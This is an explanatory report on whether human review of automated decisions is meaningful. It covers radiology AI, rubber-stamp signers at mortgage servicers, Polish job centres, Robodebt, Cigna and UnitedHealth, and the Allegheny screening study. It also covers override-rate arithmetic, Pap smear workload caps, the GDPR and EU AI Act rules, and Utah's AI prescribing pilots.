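| | Korchi | Beger | Agten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | Radiologists read them with AI's help | AI drafts reports and radiologists validate them | AI reads them and people audit the results |
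| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand | Falls | Falls, and the profession splits into tiers |
| Authority | All radiologists keep it | Those who remain keep it | Only the top tier keeps it in full |

Korchi and Beger disagree mainly about whether AI will increase demand for imaging more than it increases each radiologist's output. Korchi expects that it will, while Beger expects output to grow more. Britain's shortage of radiologists, which Beger and colleagues put at 30%, suggests that any fall in their number could take some time. If there are 70 radiologists for every 100 needed, each could produce 43% more before any became surplus, even if demand didn't grow.

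Agten's forecast is the most relevant to oversight. A small group of specialists would handle the hardest cases and control the AI, and a second group would perform procedures. A large remote workforce would check AI output at high speed for little more than a trainee's pay. Their jobs would exist mainly because the law still required a signature. The low pay fits Autor and Thompson's theory, since AI would do the difficult part of routine reading and leave the approval to people.

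Beger and colleagues accept that Agten's version has the least direct evidence today, since no health system uses autonomous reading on that scale. They published the three descriptions online and invited readers to choose. Among those who shared a result, Beger's version was the most popular, and people who already worked with AI tended to choose the two gloomier versions. The readers selected themselves, so the results are weak evidence about radiologists in general.

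### What the signature protects

For now, most American radiologists look at the images themselves, so when they sign a report, they have usually made the decision themselves. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that checking the AI software's findings adds to his work and that he makes more decisions every day because of it.

But the rules protect radiologists' jobs more directly than their judgement. Medicare requires a physician to do the final reading, but it pays by the scan, so a radiologist earns more by signing faster. Radiologists had little time for each scan even before AI. Jeff Chang, who co-founded the company that employs Seth, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 scans in a night shift. If a shift lasted ten hours, that left three to four minutes per scan. A program that drafts the whole report lets a radiologist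 sign even faster.

The FDA doubts that radiologists can reliably catch the software's errors. Harrison.ai's petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change had made a program less safe or effective. The agency rejected this because doctors may not learn the correct diagnosis until after the software has misled them. A radiologist often cannot tell without a biopsy whether a suspicious spot on a mammogram is cancer.

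Hospitals can still test whether their radiologists are checking a program's results by comparing how often they override it with how often it is wrong. Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would speak to any radiologist who accepted 99 of 100 results from a program that was only 95% accurate. That radiologist must have accepted at least four of the program's five errors. The comparison works only if the hospital has measured the program's accuracy on its own patients. Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments lack the staff and systems for that kind of monitoring.

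Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns that trainees who see the AI's answer first may never develop the judgement to question it, and suggests that they interpret each image before seeing that answer. Qualified doctors may need practice too, since there are signs of skill loss among those who use AI in colonoscopies.

California recently adopted one of the two kinds of protection without the other. AB 1979 requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. The day the governor signed it, he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI and limited the defence that a clinician should have overridden the AI's mistake. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions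 about clinical standards. Existing employment and malpractice law still applies, but a radiologist whose hospital wants faster agreement with its software gained no new protection for disagreeing with the software.

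## Reviewers who only signed: mortgages, benefits and insurance claims, 2010 to 2026

A radiologist who signs a report has usually looked at the images. Mortgage companies, job centres and health insurers have also required a person to approve decisions before they took effect, but some gave that person so little time, information or freedom to disagree that the approval had almost no effect on the outcome.

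### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of American states, a lender has to go to court to take the house of a borrower who has stopped paying. It usually supports its claim with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge how much the borrower owes. As foreclosures soared after the housing crash, large mortgage companies began producing these affidavits in bulk. Outside law firms drew them up, and small teams of employees signed them.

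Jeffrey Stephan led one of these teams at GMAC Mortgage and testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. In a month of 176 working hours, that allows at most 63 seconds per document. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a Maine woman facing foreclosure, questioned him under oath. Stephan admitted that he did not read everything he swore to or check that the exhibits were attached, and that no notary watched him sign. Employees of other large banks gave similar testimony. They described how many documents they signed, but those figures do not show how many they refused.

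The companies had reason to hurry, since they often had to keep paying a loan's investors until the foreclosure was complete. Within months of Stephan's testimony, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states and other banks paused foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Borrowers who had lost their homes and claimed a share received roughly $1,480 each.

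Federal regulators examined 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, although some foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was protected by bankruptcy. A conscientious signer would therefore have approved most of the affidavits too, but Stephan's signature was no safeguard because he would have signed the wrong ones just as readily.

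### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk entered each person's details, such as age and education, and their answers to questions such as why they were looking for work. The program scored each answer and calculated how far the person was from finding a job. Profile I was for people who needed little help, and profile II was for those who could benefit from training or a subsidised job. About a third of people were put in profile III, for those the program rated hardest to place, and they could get very few of the job centre's services.

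The clerk could change the profile but had to justify the change, which gave a busy clerk a reason to accept a profile even when in doubt. The government had presented the program as a tool for advising clerks, but clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. The research organisation AlgorithmWatch attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective.

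The program's accuracy is unlikely to explain such a low rate, because 44% of job centres said in an official survey that profiling was useless in their daily work. The survey asked offices, not individual clerks, so it does not show how often clerks thought a particular profile was wrong. The official rate may also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who disliked a result could change the answers to get a different one. The loan officers had done the same when they re-entered applications until they got the credit score they wanted.

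The Warsaw digital rights group Panoptykon used freedom-of-information law to find out how the scoring worked. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set its rules in a statute instead of leaving them to a minister. The government abandoned profiling in 2019. The ruling did not settle whether clerks had exercised any real oversight.

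### Robodebt

Australia went further and removed the reviewer from most cases. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported with their tax records, and staff investigated discrepancies before claiming any money back. Robodebt, a scheme that began in 2015 and expanded in 2016, automated most of this work. Staff had previously handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak.

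Australians on benefits reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The system divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The tax office recorded A$26,000, so the system counted A$1,000 in every fortnight. It then calculated that the person had failed to report A$13,000 of income while on benefits and had to repay part of their benefits.

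Staff who asked the employer for payroll records would have found the mistake. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find it, often by producing payslips several years old. Government figures from early 2017 indicated that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing once they had explained their circumstances. This is the nearest equivalent to an override rate, and it probably understates the error rate because many people could not find their records or never saw the letter.

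The main incentive was the savings of more than a billion Australian dollars that the government had counted on. Recipients, journalists and campaigners made the errors public from late 2016. In 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency did not appeal, which avoided a binding precedent, and it kept using averaging. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A judge later put the total unlawfully claimed at about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government refunded or cancelled the debts, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

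### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

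Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It checks claims against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular conditions. If a claim's diagnosis does not match the list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a doctor in a batch. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

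Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, explained that an ordinary denial passes through a nurse and a doctor and can cost a few hundred dollars to process. If it costs $300 to reject a $250 test, the insurer saves money by paying for the test. At $200 an hour, 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs about 7 cents, so PxDx made it worthwhile to reject small claims that Cigna had previously paid. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that doing so would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million.

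Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Even if every appeal succeeded, the company would keep the savings from the other 95% of denials. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, contested the denial of a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that reviews take place after treatment, and that it is incorrect to say that doctors reject claims without examining them. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), from a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gave no alternative. It said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving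 a denial.

A more plausible defence of the speed is that if 50 claims pair the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor could judge the pairing once and apply the answer to all of them, much as a lawyer can approve a document review without reading every document. But the lawyer samples the results and can change the cut-off, whereas the doctors who signed the batches were applying a list that others had written and couldn't spot an unusual patient without opening the file. ProPublica did not establish how often the doctors refused to sign, so the override rate is unknown.

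Some Cigna doctors did open files. Debby Day reviewed requests for approval before treatment, a process separate from PxDx, and corrected errors by the nurses who prepared the cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a request for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation in which a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Cigna tracked its doctors' time to the minute, and Day said her managers warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. This is one former employee's account, but it illustrates how an employer can allow reviewers to disagree while penalising them for the time it takes.

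After the 2023 investigation, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the congressional committee that oversees health insurance, wrote to Cigna. ProPublica reports that she cited figures for prior approval requests, where about 80% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. These were not PxDx decisions, and patients with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be used as an error rate for PxDx.

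### The lawsuits over insurers' software

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They argued that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director and that the PxDx system had made the decision instead. Cigna replied that its doctors had made the decisions, because they had used the system and signed the denials.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected this reading of the plans because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with their plain language. The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the patients' account was true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had worked this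 way.

The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified any plan terms that required Cigna to cover their treatment. The rest of the case therefore depends on the unusual idea that a patient can be entitled to a doctor's decision without being entitled to payment.

Three of the six patients could not pursue that argument, because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their claims and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that other insurers have made the same defence and that it can be hard to disprove. Patients rarely see how an insurer reached its decision. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

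A fourth patient left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two who remain hope to represent everyone in the same position. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, some selected by technology-assisted review. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action continue until March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

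UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used it in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the program's prediction. For a predicted stay of 20 days, the margin is less than five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgement.

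The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to hand over documents on its internal AI review board and on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who made recommendations, but not the program's source code. These records should be more informative than the signers' job titles. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That suggests the change affected patients, though it does not show who made the decisions.

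The case was still some way from trial in the summer of 2026. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class action. In August the two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026).

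Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responded to social media posts that presented the case as news and gave the program a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that appeals reversed more than 90% of the denials that patients contested, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, but we wouldn't know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

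### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, although they also worked from a computer's recommendation. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculates from county records on the family. The score estimates how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. The highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

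For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low and were not told which. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated each score with the correct inputs and compared it with the one the screener had seen. This gave them a record of when the model had been wrong, which real workplaces usually lack.

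They found that screeners took the score into account, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it. They also found that screeners were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when this required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners had information that the model lacked. They heard the allegation, could question the caller, and could look through the family's records. If the fault had left part of a family's history out of the calculation, a screener might still see that history in the records. They also had a reason to look, because a wrong decision could leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. Cigna's doctors, by comparison, had only the basic details of a claim, and the company gave them monthly scorecards showing how many claims they had cleared.

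In 2022 the Associated Press reported research which found that screeners had departed from the model's recommendation in about a third of cases. They overrode the model more often when its score was wrong, which is evidence of good judgement. The override rate alone would not prove this, because people can also override a correct score out of habit or prejudice.

The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. Screeners may be worse at noticing errors that come from the model itself, because nothing in the records would look out of place. The researchers also did not choose at random which cases the fault affected. The county corrected the fault, but the model remained controversial, partly because of its possible effects on Black families and on parents with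 disabilities.

### How to interpret an override rate

A reviewer can override a machine when it is wrong or when it is right. Let m be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and d the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. The override rate is then

m × c + (1 − m) × d.

An employer normally knows only the total. Here are three invented reviewers who each handle 10,000 cases and override 100 of them.

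| | Machine's errors | Errors overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, accurate machine | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Hurried reviewer, poor machine | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 940 |
| Reviewer who overrides at random, poor machine | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 990 |

All three reviewers override the machine in 1% of cases, but the careful one catches 90% of its errors, the hurried one 6% and the random one 1%. A low override rate still limits how many errors a reviewer can have corrected. If the Polish program was wrong in 10% of cases, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of profiles must have left at least 90% of its errors in place. But if it was wrong in only 0.5% of cases, they could have corrected every error.

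Measurement should therefore start with how often the machine is wrong. Independent experts can take a random sample of cases, including those the reviewer approved, and decide them again without seeing the machine's answer. They need the full file, since they would otherwise miss the same errors as the reviewer. If they find no errors in 300 approved cases, the true error rate among approvals is probably below 1%.

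That result would show that the decisions were sound, but this might be due entirely to the machine. To find out whether the reviewer contributes anything, the employer has to compare c with d, as the Allegheny study in effect did. A reviewer who approves wrong and right outputs equally often adds nothing, whatever the override rate. The employer can make this comparison without waiting for a fault by mixing test cases with known errors into the reviewer's normal work, and stopping them before they affect anyone. The British mammogram experiment showed how much such cases can reveal.

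Time records are an easier check. They can show that a reviewer didn't think carefully about a case, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, though a longer time doesn't prove careful thought. Employers can also look at what happened to the reviewers who disagreed with the machine most often. If those reviewers received warnings about their speed, as Day said she did, a low override rate among their colleagues is poor evidence that they agreed with the machine.

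## Rules meant to keep human review meaningful, 1988 to 2026

Former employees said Cigna's doctors could sign 50 denials in ten seconds. No rule set a minimum time for a review. American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have had something close to such a rule since the early 1990s. Most later laws in Europe and the United States regulate who makes a decision and what that person must be able to do, but not how long the decision should take.

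### A daily limit for people who read smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist, or screener, searches the slide under a microscope and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. Slides that the screener considers normal usually get no further review, so a missed abnormality may go undetected until the woman's next test.

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that cut-rate laboratories were giving screeners an incentive to rush. Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010) credits that report with opening the way to a new federal law. The pathologist Ann Moriarty told Paxton that some laboratories had paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. In 1989 California closed a laboratory in Tarzana that handled nearly 700,000 tests a year. Officials said each screener there was reading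 more than 100 slides a day. *Measure on Pap Smear Standards Advances* (Los Angeles Times, 1989), as later corrected, reports that inspectors checked 1,103 tests and found 143 in which the laboratory had missed possible signs of disease. None of the 143 was a cancer, and the laboratory disputed the findings.

The US Congress's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* required the health department to set a maximum number of cytology slides that one person could read per day. It also required laboratories to record how many slides each person read and how many hours they spent reading them. The department set the maximum at 100 slides, read over no less than eight hours. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an FDA official, attributes that number to expert consensus.

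The cap allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. It is proportionally lower for anyone who screens for less than eight hours, so four hours allows 50 slides, and it applies to a person's total across all employers. A supervisor must assess each screener's accuracy every six months and set a personal limit, which can be lower than 100. The rules forbid laboratories from using the cap as a target. If a screener exceeds the cap, the laboratory must re-read every slide from that day.

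Laboratories must also re-read at least 10% of the slides that screeners have passed as normal. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that a second reading finds only about 30% of the abnormal smears that the first one missed, so re-reading a random tenth of the slides would catch about 3 in every 100 missed cases.

A second reading also makes a laboratory look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 smears are abnormal and the screeners find 80. Even if the laboratory re-read every smear the screeners had called normal, it would find only 6 of the 20 they had missed. It would then conclude that the screeners had found 80 of 86 abnormal smears, or 93%, when they had found 80%.

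### Slides that a machine has read first

In 2003 the FDA approved an imaging system that scans each slide and picks out 22 small areas for the screener to examine. If all 22 look normal, the screener can pass the slide without searching the rest of it. Otherwise the screener has to search the whole slide. The agency at first allowed up to 200 of these slides a day, but laboratories counted them inconsistently, so in 2010 it explained how to count them.

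| What the screener examines | Counts as | Time this assumes | Most slides in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected areas only | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes | 200 |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes | 100 |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes | 66 |

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, tested what happens when screeners using this system work faster. Three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to go about 15% faster. Their average rose from 88 slides a day to 118. They searched the whole slide 20% of the time instead of 25%. The share of smears in which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4% to 8.3%,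 according to the study's summary, though its counts for the three screeners give 8.6% for the final phase.

The screeners said afterwards that they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them search the whole slide. Two had used a timer to keep up their pace. By the FDA's 2010 method, their average day in the final phase counts as about 83 slides in 6.7 hours of screening, and the cap for that time is 84. They had found fewer abnormalities even though they stayed within the limit. The study had only three screeners and no comparison group, but Elsheikh reports that a similar study of a rival system had similar results.

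The American Society of Cytopathology responded with stricter advice, published in CAP Today. It recommended that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day, counted by the FDA's method, and that they search at least 15% of machine-read slides in full. The 15% minimum makes it harder to save time by skipping the full search.

Newer systems photograph the slide and use AI to assemble a gallery of suspicious cells. Under the instructions for one of them, Hologic's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), each case counts as half a slide, which again allows 200 a day. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy compared*, found that screeners using it averaged 65 seconds a case. The cap allows more than twice that much time but doesn't require screeners to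 use it.

Hologic found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy among 12 screeners, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds. This compares different people, so the fast ones may simply be more skilled. In the Indianapolis study, the same people were asked to speed up, which is closer to what an employer does.

Early results in ordinary use are better than the Indianapolis study might suggest. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dallas laboratory that adopted Hologic's system in August 2024. The average screener's daily caseload rose from 74.5 to 94.7, and the number of screeners working each day fell from 10.4 to 8.1. The share of smears the laboratory reported as abnormal rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, though some of the extra findings may have been false alarms. Hologic employees co-wrote this study and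 the one that timed the screeners.

Moriarty believed that workload limits were one of the main reasons smear reading improved after 1988. They probably helped end quotas of 200 slides a day, but the same law introduced re-reading and proficiency tests, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the cap. Supervisors made little use of personal limits. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that at least 95% of screeners had their personal limit set at the maximum, and he had never seen a laboratory notice that someone had exceeded a limit. The cap rules out the most extreme haste and gives inspectors a number to check, but it is a poor guide to how fast a particular person can work accurately. New York has had a stricter cap of 80 cervical slides a day, but the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising it to 100.

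### Europe's right to a human decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

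The word "solely" makes it easy to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. European regulators anticipated this in guidelines finalised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This comes close to defining real authority, although it sets no minimum time for review.

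The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement had been little more than symbolic.

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

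In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The credit agency could avoid explaining the score because it had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

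The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision by having a person approve it. It also places duties on the company that knows how the score works. But it does not give loan officers more time or freedom to disagree with the score, and it leaves open how heavily a lender can rely on a score before the scoring itself counts as an automated decision.

### State laws on denials of care

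California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, followed the investigations and lawsuits over insurers' software. It bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, and that person has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

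The duty to consider the patient's history is probably the most useful part, because a doctor who never opens the file cannot have met it. An auditor could use the computer's access records to check whether the file was opened. But the act sets no minimum time and no daily limit, so it would be hard to fault a doctor who opened each file for 20 seconds and agreed with the software. The act also does not cover self-funded plans, in which an employer pays the claims itself. According to the health research organisation KFF, these plans cover more than 60% of American workers with insurance through their job.

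Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's took effect in July 2026 and requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making any part of a decision to deny care, and its insurance commissioner can audit how companies use them. Arizona's law describes what a good reviewer should do, but a regulator would need time records or test cases to check whether a medical director does it.

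### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes in more detail what an overseer should be able to do. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or form part of certain medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

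- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

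These duties address several failures in earlier cases. Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual would conflict with the first. The duty on automation bias is weaker, because people can know about the bias and still show it. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how many of the system's errors overseers catch, so an organisation could provide the training, override button and written instructions without finding out whether they work.

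Nobody will be able to judge the results for some time. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

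### Whether people can do what the rules demand

The legal scholar Ben Green questioned the whole approach in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world, which were of three kinds: some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that a person be able to override the machine, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight required. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow bad advice and override good advice.

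Green also argued that such policies can do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the front-line worker may get the blame when the algorithm fails. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, then get democratic approval before going ahead.

Later research gives his first argument some support. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 106 experiments as evidence that a person and an AI working together often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Most of those experiments predate today's leading AI models.

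One reply is that catching errors is only part of a human reviewer's purpose. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person may also be there to treat someone with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend and design the job for it. This is a fair criticism of judging all oversight by accuracy, but it does not justify a law that is meant to prevent wrong decisions and fails to do so.

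In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux argues that institutions should plan for overseers who may be incompetent or have bad incentives, for example by checking the overseers and making some decisions collectively. This is compatible with much of what Green proposes.

Allegheny County's call screeners overrode the risk score more often when it was wrong, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Green. But that evidence came from an accidental fault, and Green's proposal would require an agency to look for such evidence deliberately before relying on its reviewers.

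The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reached conclusions similar to Green's. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong or unreliable.

| Subject | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The system | It will operate only in the expected conditions. It will hand unusual cases to a person. |
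| The person and the system together | Automation does not influence human judgement. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. The person has the authority to decide. People and machines do better together. The person has a workable way to override the system. Explanations improve oversight. Oversight can make up for the system's faults. |
| The person | The person knows what to do, is able to do it and has intentions that fit the role. |

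Many laws and products rely on explanations, so the assumption about them matters. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression significantly less accurately when they received a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation.

The last assumption in the table concerns reviewers who have the power to intervene but little wish to. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. The EDPS also reports that some job centre managers in the Polish case discouraged or prohibited staff from changing the program's profiles, so training would have done little for those clerks.

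The EDPS chose many of its cases because oversight had failed, so the cases show that each assumption can be wrong, but not how often. It recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time and protect them from reprisals. It also wants organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but the EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation and creates no new duties.

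### Utah's plan for reducing review

Utah, by contrast, has planned how physicians will check AI's work less over time. The state can relax its rules for companies that test AI under supervision. In Utah's first prescribing pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

A second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before it is issued once the first 100 patients have been treated, and many prescriptions after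 the 500th patient may never get a physician's review. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm.

The number of patients is weak evidence by itself. If the AI made a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100, there would still be a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing none in the first 100. Even 500 patients without a serious mistake would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.6%. That limit may be low enough for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

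These calculations also assume that the physician notices every mistake, which automation bias makes unlikely. The state could have physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. It could also add invented patients whom the AI should refuse to treat.

Some harms take time to appear or affect few people. Acne creams often take six to twelve weeks to work, so a busy service could treat its 500th patient before anyone knew how the first 100 had fared. If 1 patient in 50 is pregnant, which makes some acne treatments unsuitable, the first 100 will include about two pregnant patients. The AI should have to pass a separate test for patients like these before physicians check its work less.

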